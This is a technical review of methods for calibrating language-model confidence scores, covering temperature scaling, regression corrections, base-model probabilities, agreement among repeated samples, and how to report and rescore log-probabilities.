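| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 2.79 | 0.94 |

The last three raw values are less than 0.01 apart, while the corrected ones span 0.14. Rescaling keeps their order, so AUROC doesn't change. Tied values stay tied, and a value of exactly one stays at one.

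With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.72 and splits the rest evenly among three alternatives. On another question, its answer has 0.70 and one alternative has the remaining 0.30. At T = 2, the first answer falls to 0.48 and the second only to 0.60. Temperature scaling can also break ties, because it uses the probabilities of all the options, not just the top one.

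The divisor of 3.3 comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They fitted the temperature on 40,000 questions not used in the main experiment. The model answered 75.6% of these correctly, and T = 3.3 gave the lowest ECE, 0.09. The Brier score was 0.15, compared with 0.18 for a constant confidence of 0.756.

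AUROC was 0.88. Temperature can't change the ranking when there are two options, so the raw values must already have separated right answers from wrong ones this well. The remaining error of 0.09 suggests that no single temperature corrects the whole range of values.

This temperature is separate from the one used to generate text. Gemma wrote its answers at a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers used 3.3 only to convert the logits of the two answer letters into confidence values. Generating text at 3.3 would have changed the answers, because the model would have chosen an option with a raw probability of 0.99 in only 80% of runs.

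### Logistic and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the confidence values:

corrected value = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is the recorded value on any scale the researcher chooses, and the software fits the slope a and the intercept b. If s is the log-odds, with a = 1/3.3 and b = 0, then the formula gives the corrected values in the table above. The intercept is useful when a model is usually wrong. On two-option questions, a value that starts above 0.5 stays above 0.5 after temperature scaling, even if the model is right only 40% of the time, but a negative intercept can lower it below 0.5.

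Logistic regression can also reverse the order of confidence values. In the previous section's example, answers with a confidence of 0.92 were right 99% of the time, and answers with a confidence of 0.99 were right 92% of the time. A regression with a negative slope would return the true accuracies. Temperature scaling could not, because it always gives higher values to the answers that started at 0.99.

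Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the values closest to the labels, by squared error, that never fall as confidence rises. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, use it to measure calibration without bins. The usual algorithm sorts the answers by confidence and averages neighbors that are out of order, as in this invented example:

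| Confidence | Label | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 (wrong) | 0 |
| 0.97 | 1 (right) | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 (right) | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1 (right) | 1 |

The second and third labels are out of order, so both answers get the average of the two labels, 0.5. The method creates new ties and assigns complete certainty based on two correct answers. More data makes the steps more reliable. If accuracy falls as confidence rises, isotonic regression can only merge the groups. In the example with 0.92 and 0.99, it would return 0.955 for every answer.

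### Stretching the top of the scale

Logistic regression works poorly on raw probabilities near one because its score changes linearly with the input. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the score ten times as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999, although each step cuts the implied chance of error tenfold.

Converting each value to −ln(1−p) before fitting spaces 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 evenly, at 2.30, 4.61, 6.91 and 9.21. Log-odds are almost the same in this range and differ noticeably only for lower values. Both conversions let the regression assign clearly different values to 0.99 and 0.9999.

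Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, tested rescaling in cascades, which send a question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if confidence is low. On multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probability p of the most likely option to −ln(1−p). On other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "Y".

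The paper gives the second score as log(1/(1−p)) when p is at least 0.5 and log(1/p) when p is lower. These formulas give 0.1 and 0.9 the same score, 2.30, so log(1/p) is probably missing a minus sign. Log-odds would treat high and low values symmetrically with a single formula.

Zellinger and Thomson fitted each regression on about 300 answers and tested most of them on 1,000 or more. They compared regressions with and without the conversion, so any improvement comes from the change of scale. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the conversion reduced ECE from 14.8% to 4.7%. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark in the paper's table, ECE fell in 46, rose in four and stayed the same in four. The paper gives an average reduction of 28.2%, but the individual entries in the table average about 37%.

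A raw value of exactly one becomes infinite after the conversion, so the largest finite converted value in the fitting data replaces it. This happened on 45.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o mini, 22.7% for GPT-4o and only 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. The replacement allows the regression to run, but all the affected answers from a model still get the same corrected value. So even though GPT-4o mini's ECE is low, the corrected values can't distinguish right from wrong answers within that 45.7%.

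### Has the information been lost?

Ties like these are central to a dispute about polarized models, which put nearly all their probability on one answer whether or not it is correct. Müller and colleagues argue that such a model "has lost any discriminative signal", and that rescaling cannot recover information the scores no longer contain. They point out that temperature scaling and Platt scaling assume the order of the scores is still somewhat related to correctness, and they advise users to check this before relying on a confidence threshold.

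Rescaling cannot separate answers that have identical confidence values. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of one and 700 are right. Temperature scaling would leave every value at one. Once the infinite log-odds are replaced with finite values, Platt scaling or isotonic regression would return 0.70 for every answer. The corrected values would be calibrated but would not help in choosing which answers to review.

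Rescaling can separate values that are close but not identical, such as 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, even though a ten-bin diagram puts them in the same bin. Gemma's raw values had an AUROC of 0.88 even though they needed a divisor of 3.3. Müller and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on calibration plots and the distribution of scores. They reported AUROC but did not use it to judge the models, and they did not test a correction. They explain when rescaling must fail, but they do not establish how many polarized models have reached that point.

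Lamb and colleagues found that a single fitted temperature can improve both calibration and discrimination, which seems to contradict this. They tested three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each model answered every question ten times, and a smaller language model grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers calculated confidence from these groups in seven ways. The simplest uses each group's share of the samples, and another weights the samples by the probability of their text.

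To fit the temperature, they used roughly 60,000 questions per dataset with known answers, adjusting it to improve the model's predictions of the answer tokens. They chose among versions of the procedure on 2,000 further questions and tested on another 2,000. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the probability-weighted score, where calibration error is ECE with equal-count bins:

| Dataset | Fitted temperature | Calibration error, fixed vs. fitted | AUROC, fixed vs. fitted |
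|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.07 | 0.159 vs. 0.066 | 0.831 vs. 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.318 vs. 0.084 | 0.747 vs. 0.799 |
| SQuAD | 2.20 | 0.048 vs. 0.060 | 0.654 vs. 0.702 |

The baseline is the stronger of two fixed temperatures, 1.0 and 0.5. The paper labels it 0.5, but the labels may be swapped, because most results with a fitted temperature of 1.00 match this baseline. The exception for calibration is SQuAD, where the fitted temperature made it slightly worse. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, so the models were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated.

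Lamb and colleagues sampled new answers at the fitted temperature, so the higher AUROC doesn't come from rescaling existing scores. In their study, unlike in the Gemma experiment, one temperature controls both the text and the confidence values.

Raising the sampling temperature can help distinguish answers that would otherwise both get a confidence of one. Suppose the top answers to two questions have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 at a temperature of 1, and each has one rival. All ten samples agree 90% of the time on the first question and 99% of the time on the second, so both answers usually get a confidence of one. At a temperature of 2.41, the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.95, and all ten samples agree only 25% and 57% of the time. The token probabilities already differed at the lower temperature, but ten samples were too few to show the difference.

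The two papers don't conflict, because Müller and colleagues discuss corrections to a finished score, while Lamb and colleagues produce a new score from the token distribution. Resampling would also fail if the token probabilities were unrelated to correctness.

Part of the gain in AUROC may also come from a change in the answers. In the main test, the final answer came from the group with the highest confidence, and that group can change with the temperature. A further test used the greedy answer, which is the same at every temperature, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the groups. In that test, the fitted temperature improved Qwen's AUROC with all seven scores on TriviaQA and SQuAD, but with only two of the seven on Natural Questions.

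Corrections more flexible than a single temperature did worse in most of the main comparisons. One used a small network to choose a temperature for each token, and another fitted a separate slope and intercept for every token in the vocabulary. Lamb and colleagues think the small network overfitted to common words and punctuation, which are frequent but have little to do with whether an answer is right. The network often reached almost zero loss on the fitting data and still produced worse confidence values. A single temperature is not flexible enough to overfit in this way.

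### Using the base model's probabilities

Another approach replaces the post-trained model's score with one based on its base model, which is often better calibrated. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions that need no labeled answers. BaseCal-ReEval gives the prompt and the finished answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that model assigns to the answer's tokens.

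BaseCal-Proj estimates the base model's probabilities without running the full base model on each answer. The post-trained model generates the answer as usual, and a linear function maps its final internal state at each token, a long list of numbers, to an estimate of the base model's state. The base model's output layer then turns that estimate into probabilities. To fit the linear function, the researchers ran both models on the same text and minimized the squared difference between the estimated and actual base model states.

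Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with seven to eight billion parameters on five datasets. These are the ECEs averaged over the three models:

| Dataset | Model's own probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
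| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

ReEval reduced average ECE by 56% and Proj by 50% compared with the models' own probabilities. The improvement also held for larger models. On TriviaQA, Proj reduced the ECE of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 0.209 to 0.050. But a temperature fitted on labels did much better on three of the datasets, where BaseCal's errors were still between 0.18 and 0.32. BaseCal also requires access to the weights of both models, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

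Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training, since a linear function can recover it from the model's internal states. Lower ECE alone doesn't prove this, because subtracting a constant from every value would also reduce an overconfident model's ECE. They also found that answers above any confidence threshold were more accurate when the confidence values came from BaseCal-Proj than when they came from the model's own probabilities. This is weak evidence too, since lower values leave fewer answers above the threshold.

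The Brier scores on MMLU are more informative. DACA, an earlier method, also uses the base model, but only to choose a temperature for the post-trained model's own probabilities. DACA and BaseCal-Proj had similar calibration errors, so differences in their Brier scores should mostly reflect how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. BaseCal-Proj scored better for Llama (0.150 against 0.180) and OLMo-2 (0.177 against 0.190), and slightly worse for Qwen (0.166 against 0.162). So in two of the three models, the internal states seem to hold information that the rescaled probabilities lack. This is compatible with the argument of Müller and colleagues, which concerns the scores and not the rest of the network.

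### Why a correction may not carry over

A fitted correction depends on how often answers with a given raw value were right in the fitting data. At T = 3.3, a raw value of 0.99 becomes 0.80. That is too low for a new task where such answers are right 95% of the time, and too high for one where they are right 60% of the time.

Tan and colleagues tested how well calibration transfers between datasets by fitting on one of four question-answering datasets and testing on the others, using Llama 3.1 8B. With temperature scaling, ECE was on average 0.089 higher on the new datasets than on the original one, which they attribute to differences in accuracy. BaseCal-Proj's error hardly changed, presumably because it never uses correctness labels. But temperature scaling had a much lower error on the original datasets, so these results imply that its average ECE on the new datasets was still lower, at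 about 0.15 compared with 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj.

Fitted temperatures vary widely. Lamb and colleagues fitted a new one for each model and dataset, with results from 1.00 to 2.41. For Llama 3.1 8B and the simplest score, they were 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions. On the latitude questions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a temperature of 2.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.3 for the 12B version. A raw value of 0.99 becomes 0.86 at 2.5 and 0.80 at 3.3. They kept 3.3 for the 12B model's later experiments, though it may not have suited the four-option factual questions, which the model answered correctly only 40.5% of the time.

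Changing how the program collects the scores can also invalidate a correction. For example, moving the model's own answer into a user message changes the model's confidence, so the correction needs a new fit. Switching from greedy to sampled answers also requires a new fit. On two-option questions, a greedy answer never has a raw probability below 0.5, so a correction fitted on greedy answers has no data for the lower values that sampling sometimes produces.

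Decoder settings can have a large effect on corrected values even when the model and the questions stay the same. Suppose a researcher fits T = 3.3 on raw probabilities, and the software later switches to returning probabilities adjusted for a sampling temperature of 0.5. With two options, that setting doubles the log-odds, so a raw value of 0.99 becomes 0.9999, and the correction gives 0.94 instead of 0.80. Doubling T to 6.6 would fix this, but no T can correct a value that top-p sampling has turned into exactly one.

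## Does agreement among repeated samples give a better confidence value?

Asking the model the same questions again can separate two answers that have the same recorded value, which rescaling can't do. Agreement among the answers is often better calibrated than a score from a single response, especially when the model reasons before it answers. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and with few samples many of the values are exactly one.

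### Counting answers instead of tokens

To calculate answer consistency, a researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and divides each group's size by the number of samples. In an example from *CaliDist* (2026), an answer that appears in 12 of 15 samples gets a confidence of 0.8. Grouping is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For free text, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted two answers as the same if each implied the other.

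The share estimates the total probability of an answer over every chain of reasoning r that the model might write:

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer | r)

An answer's probability is a sum over all the reasoning traces that lead to it, and a single trace supplies only one term. Suppose a model is equally likely to set up a problem in two ways, one leading to 12 and the other to 15. By the time it writes the final number, its reasoning has already determined the answer, so the number gets a probability of 0.99 either way. The recorded value is therefore 0.99 in nearly every run, even though only about half of the runs end in 12. Repeated sampling reveals this split, and it counts every run that ends in 12, whichever method the run used.

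Althoubi cites a test by Bahuguna on graduate-level science questions, in which samples that disagreed with the majority gave their answers as decisively as those that agreed. The disagreeing samples had a median margin of 20.52 on the natural-log scale, a probability ratio of about 800 million to one.

### Four methods on the same responses

Müller and colleagues compared answer consistency with three scores that don't need repeated samples. They collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Their total of up to 20 models includes the separate answer-letter experiment. They used 250 questions from each of seven science and arithmetic datasets and drew ten samples per prompt. All four methods scored the same saved responses, so differences in their results can't come from differences in the text.

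| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency | Share of the ten samples with the same answer | Rose with accuracy and was well calibrated |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a probability that its answer is right | A few high numbers dominated |
| P(True) | Probability of the label "True" when the model judges its answer | Many values near one |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Product of token scores that ignore harmless changes of wording | Nearly zero for long responses |

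Stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy in instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) depends on the probability of a single label, so it is also subject to the polarization that the same researchers found in answer letters.

Claim-conditioned probability uses a separate model to sort the most likely alternative tokens at each position into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it, so a choice between synonyms doesn't count as doubt. Müller and colleagues multiplied the token scores over the whole response, and responses to the graduate-level questions averaged 2,403 tokens. If every token scored 0.99, the product would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. One sorting mistake could also pull down the entire score, and grammatical words added noise. The method was designed for individual claims, so this result is mainly evidence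 against multiplying token scores over long texts.

On multiple-choice questions, the evidence for answer consistency is less direct than it looks in the plots. To avoid any preference for a particular letter, the researchers had the model judge each option in a separate prompt, so every answer was a "yes" or a "no". If seven samples are "yes" and three are "no", one group is right and the other is wrong. The accuracy at a confidence of 0.3 is therefore always one minus the accuracy at 0.7, and the accuracy at 0.5 is always one half, so half of the calibration curve follows from the other half. The arithmetic questions don't have this symmetry, and agreement also rose with accuracy there.

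### When wrong answers agree

Müller and colleagues list three conditions that make agreement misleading:

- The model makes the same mistake repeatedly.
- The question has several valid readings. Asked for the capital of Georgia, a model might name Tbilisi in half of the samples and Atlanta in the other half.
- The grouping step merges different answers or splits equivalent ones.

They found no sign that any of these was systematic in their tests. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that repeated mistakes were common. In that study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1. These are some of the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options:

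| Model and prompt | Mean agreement | Accuracy of the most common answer | ECE | Errors when agreement is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no request for reasoning | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, no request for reasoning | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of the entries, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. Fifty samples are enough to rule out sampling noise as the main cause of this. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. However, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and a fixed model version, and got the same mean agreement and accuracy for GPT-4.1.

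Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the conflict with the results of Müller and colleagues. When a model answers with a letter and no reasoning, its samples can differ only in the letter, so the share of samples with a given letter just estimates that letter's probability. If the probability is near zero or one, the share will be too. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the calibration error in Ding's data, as one would expect if uncertainty during the reasoning can produce different answers.

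The order of the answer options also matters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The content of its most common answer stayed the same in every order on only 35% of the questions, so some of the agreement among samples came from an option's position in the list.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same, and drew eight samples per problem to measure the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On competition mathematics, reasoning raised that chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It also rose in all nine usable comparisons limited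 to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the harder problems that remain unsolved with reasoning don't fully explain the increase.

With reasoning on, the models were also wrong less often. The share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer errors to detect, but agreement is worse at detecting them.

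Tan, Sun and colleagues studied unanimous errors, in which all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 repeat the wrong answer that greedy decoding gives. On science questions, larger models made far fewer other errors, but unanimous errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among samples, separated correct answers from other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from unanimous errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54.

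That failure is nearly inevitable, because the researchers had selected errors with perfect agreement, and no correct answer can have higher agreement. P(True), however, reached 0.53 to 0.75 on the unanimous errors and beat semantic entropy in seven of eight tests, so a score that does poorly overall can still help where agreement fails.

Checking answers with a second model may also help. When Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated that answer on only 9.6% of the questions. Ding found more overlap, but counted only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of 15 such questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. A second model often avoids the first one's mistake, but when both are wrong, their agreement can look like confirmation.

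### Unanimous samples are not certain

An answer that recurs in 95% of samples has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, of being unanimous in ten samples. With four samples, the probability is 0.81. The table gives the chance of a unanimous result for other recurrence rates:

| Recurrence rate | 4 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
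| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Agreement therefore clusters at one just as token probabilities do, and for a simpler reason: a small sample often misses the rarer answers.

Choosing the most common answer after seeing the samples biases the confidence value upward. If two answers are equally likely, the share of samples giving the more common answer averages 0.69 with four samples and 0.62 with ten, although the true rate is 0.5. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids this bias by fixing one sampled answer and counting how many of the other samples match it. The formula in Müller and colleagues' paper also leaves out the response it scores. With ten samples, this gives values in ninths, but their plots use tenths.

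A Beta estimate accounts for the small number of samples. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which recurrence rates are plausible before any sampling. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to estimate a model's success rate from repeated attempts, and the same calculation works for recurrence. If an answer appears in k of n samples, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its mean is:

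estimated recurrence rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

For unanimous samples, this gives:

| Samples, all the same | Estimated rate | The rate exceeds this value with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A uniform prior gives values that are too low if most questions have recurrence rates near one. A researcher can instead fit the prior to other questions. With a Beta(9, 1) prior, whose mean is 0.9, ten unanimous samples give 0.95. Neither prior gives a value of one, but all unanimous answers still get the same value. The correction estimates only how often the model repeats an answer, so GPT-4.1's high agreement on wrong answers would stay high.

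A few samples can be enough to choose the winner of a vote. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to decide when to stop sampling. After four unanimous votes, the probability that the leading answer would keep its majority under unlimited sampling is 0.97. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate. But four unanimous votes are too few to tell whether an answer's recurrence rate is 0.8 or 0.99.

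When answers are short, token probabilities can replace some of the sampling. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) uses beam search, which keeps several likely texts at once, to find distinct answers and then weights them by their probabilities. In one example, a model names Canberra as the capital of the Australian state of Victoria in all five samples, while beam search gives that answer a confidence of 0.90. The lower value is a better estimate of how likely the model is to write Canberra, but the correct answer is Melbourne.

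Beam search with ten candidates provably has a smaller expected squared error than ten random samples whenever the candidates hold more than 84.2% of the total probability. This was true of 22.7% of the trivia questions tested, and beam search often does better below that level too. The method is poorly suited to long reasoning because ten complete traces would hold almost none of the probability.

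### Ties and the accuracy-rejection curve

Ties can also make agreement look like a much better confidence measure than it is. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé compared five confidence scores for Qwen3-32B as it sorted film reviews, questions and product searches into categories. They computed agreement from four samples drawn at a temperature of 1, so the score had at most four possible values.

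They measured each score with an accuracy-rejection curve. The system rejects its least confident answers first, and the curve shows the accuracy of the answers that remain. A larger area under the curve is better. With tied scores, the curve has only a few real points, and the area depends on how the researcher connects them:

| Score | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
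| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, two best guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Probability of the category's tokens | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

The extra area comes mostly from drawing a straight line across tied answers, as an invented example shows. Four samples agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and 70% of those answers are right, compared with 40% of the other 200. Once the system has rejected the 200, it can't improve further, because the remaining answers all tie. But by convention the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. A straight line to that point rises steadily from 0.70 to 1, although no threshold gives the accuracies in between. The total area is 0.81 with straight lines and 0.69 with steps. Rejecting tied answers at random would also give about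 0.69, so the steps are much closer to what a user would get.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same reversal, with agreement falling from first to last place among four methods. Qwen's agreement scores improved when the model reasoned first. Their AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.622, and their calibration error fell from 0.296 to 0.223.

Merdjanovska and colleagues broke most of the ties in stated confidence by replacing each digit with the average of the digits the model might have produced, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model might output "95" when the first digit had a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second had a probability of 0.9 of being 5 and 0.1 of being 0. The averages are 8.8 and 4.5, so the new confidence value is 10 × 8.8 + 4.5, or 92.5.

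This reduced the share of ratings at the five most common values from 92% to 1% and raised the area with steps from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the best score in the table. Calibration error hardly changed (0.235 before and 0.234 after), so the improvement was in sorting answers. The method needs only one response per question, but the vendor has to provide token probabilities.

### The effect of sampling temperature

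Agreement also depends on the temperature. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, using language models that decided which of two responses was better. For most models, calibration error was highest at 0, lowest at 0.7 and higher again at higher temperatures. At 0, greedy decoding repeats the same verdict, so every answer gets a confidence of one and the calibration error equals the error rate.

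Even with ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, agreement was too high for Llama models and too low for Qwen models. On judgments with a verifiable answer, the share of samples that gave the majority verdict had an expected calibration error of 0.202 for Llama 70B and 0.137 for Qwen 32B. Stated confidence had lower errors, 0.131 and 0.108, although Müller and colleagues found the opposite on science questions. The best method in the study was a small classifier that Radharapu and colleagues trained on the judge's internal state, which had errors below 0.03 for both models. It requires labeled examples and access to that state.

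Changing the sampling temperature can shift agreement without changing accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's mean agreement fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while its accuracy stayed near 37% up to about 1.6. Mean agreement could therefore be far above accuracy or close to it, depending on the temperature the researcher chose.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses this dependence to calibrate models that answer questions about another model's internal state. It, picks the temperature at which mean agreement matches accuracy on a few labeled examples. Five examples were enough to bring calibration error on the rest close to the lowest found across a range of temperatures. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. Accuracy alone did not predict it, so the temperature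 had to be fitted separately for each model.

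## How should confidences from sampled outputs be reported?

Changing the temperature, the software version or the averaging method can change confidence values even when the model and its accuracy stay the same, so readers need to know how the researcher produced the values to interpret them. The steps below follow the order of an experiment. Published measurements support some of them, and the others are inferences, labeled as such.

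### What to record

| Record | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, including its post-training | A base model and its post-trained version can have very different probabilities. | Evidence |
| Software and its exact version | Versions differ in whether they return raw or processed values. | Evidence |
| Number format and attention code | Rounding can change which token is most likely. | Evidence |
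| Temperature, truncation and penalties | They change which tokens the sampler draws. | Evidence |
| Raw or processed values | Processed values can be near one because of the settings alone. | Evidence |
| Full prompt and chat template | The same answer gets a different probability in a different context. | Evidence |
| Token IDs of the prompt and output | The same text can consist of different tokens. | Evidence |
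| Rank of each sampled token | It shows where the sampler passed over the most likely token. | Inference |
| Why each output ended | An output that hit the length limit may contain no answer. | Inference |

A minimum version number is not enough. Bao and colleagues list their software in unusual detail, but they give the vLLM version as "0.6.4.post1 or later", which covers both the older sampler, which returned processed values, and the newer one, which returns raw values by default. This matters little for their main runs, which used a temperature of 0, but in a sampled experiment readers would not know which kind of value was reported.

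The number format matters because small rounding differences add up inside a network. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two implementations of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. In float32, their logits all agreed to within 0.0001. In bfloat16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the most likely token changed on 8.0% of prompts.

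Researchers should save token IDs because text alone doesn't determine the tokens. A model can write "The" as one token or as "T" followed by "he", but converting the finished text back into tokens normally gives the single token. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) tested four models on arithmetic and word problems and found that this conversion changed up to 5.2% of the outputs but at most 0.08% of the tokens. Changes that rare would hardly affect a mean over tokens, but a single changed token could determine the minimum. Rebuilding a conversation from its parts is riskier. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, applying a chat template again changed the text itself in four of six conversations, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine cases.

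### Name the score and the event

A paper should state which token's probability it uses, which part of the output the confidence covers and how it combines the values. For example, it could report the "geometric mean of the raw sampled-token probabilities over the final answer, without the reasoning or the end marker". The term "mean log-probability" doesn't specify any of the three.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) leaves two details of its confidence calculation unclear. It describes saving the log-probability of the most likely token at each step, but its formula uses that of the token in the response, which can be a different token under sampling. It also excludes control tokens whose log-probability is exactly zero, which is sensible because they carry no information about the answer. But it calls the remaining tokens "non-zero", so it may also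 have excluded ordinary tokens whose probability rounded to one, which would remove the most confident values from the average.

The paper should also state what counts as success, such as a matching answer letter, a passed test or a judge model's approval. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that common ways of marking free-text answers, including word overlap with a reference answer and judgment by another model, disagree substantially. Choosing among them after seeing the results could improve a particular method's ranking, so researchers should choose the marking rule before they compare methods.

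A report should also state how it handled unreadable answers. Ding counted them as wrong. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) instead left out two combinations of model and dataset that often produced malformed responses. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need the number of affected outputs to judge how much it matters.

### Rescoring saved text

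Rescoring means running the model again over text it has already written to obtain the raw probability of each token. The tokens are fixed, so this involves no sampling:

1. Join the saved token IDs of the prompt and the output into one sequence.
2. Run the model over the whole sequence in a single pass, which produces logits at every position.
3. Pair the logits at each position with the next token, because the logits at position 10 predict token 11.
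4. Apply the softmax at T = 1, without truncation or penalties, and save the log-probability of each actual token.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a paper on detecting plagiarism, calculates its log-probabilities this way. vLLM's prompt_logprobs option returns a log-probability for each input token, as a reply in the forum thread *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains.

Suppose a program recorded Canberra at 0.907 because it sampled at a temperature of 0.5, or at exactly 1 because it used top-p sampling. Rescoring returns the raw probability of 0.70 in both cases. If the program keeps the full distribution, rescoring can also recover the top-token probability and the entropy at each position. Rescoring doesn't change which tokens the sampler drew, and temperature affects that choice, so runs at different temperatures can still have different average raw values.

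Rescored values don't exactly match those computed during generation, because text-generation and training programs do the arithmetic differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference on about 12 million sampled tokens from each of two models. For an ordinary (dense) model, 99% of the differences in log-odds were below 0.336, enough to move a probability of 0.99 to 0.986 or 0.993 at most. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, 99% were below 1.055, enough to move 0.99 to 0.972 or 0.996. In a smaller sample from that model, the two programs sent the token through different subnetworks in at least one layer at 92% of positions.

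A few tokens differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found small average differences in log-probability, but the largest were near 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one greedy answer, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program assigned the highest probability to a colon and a line break. Even the same program can return slightly different values depending on how many requests it processes at once.

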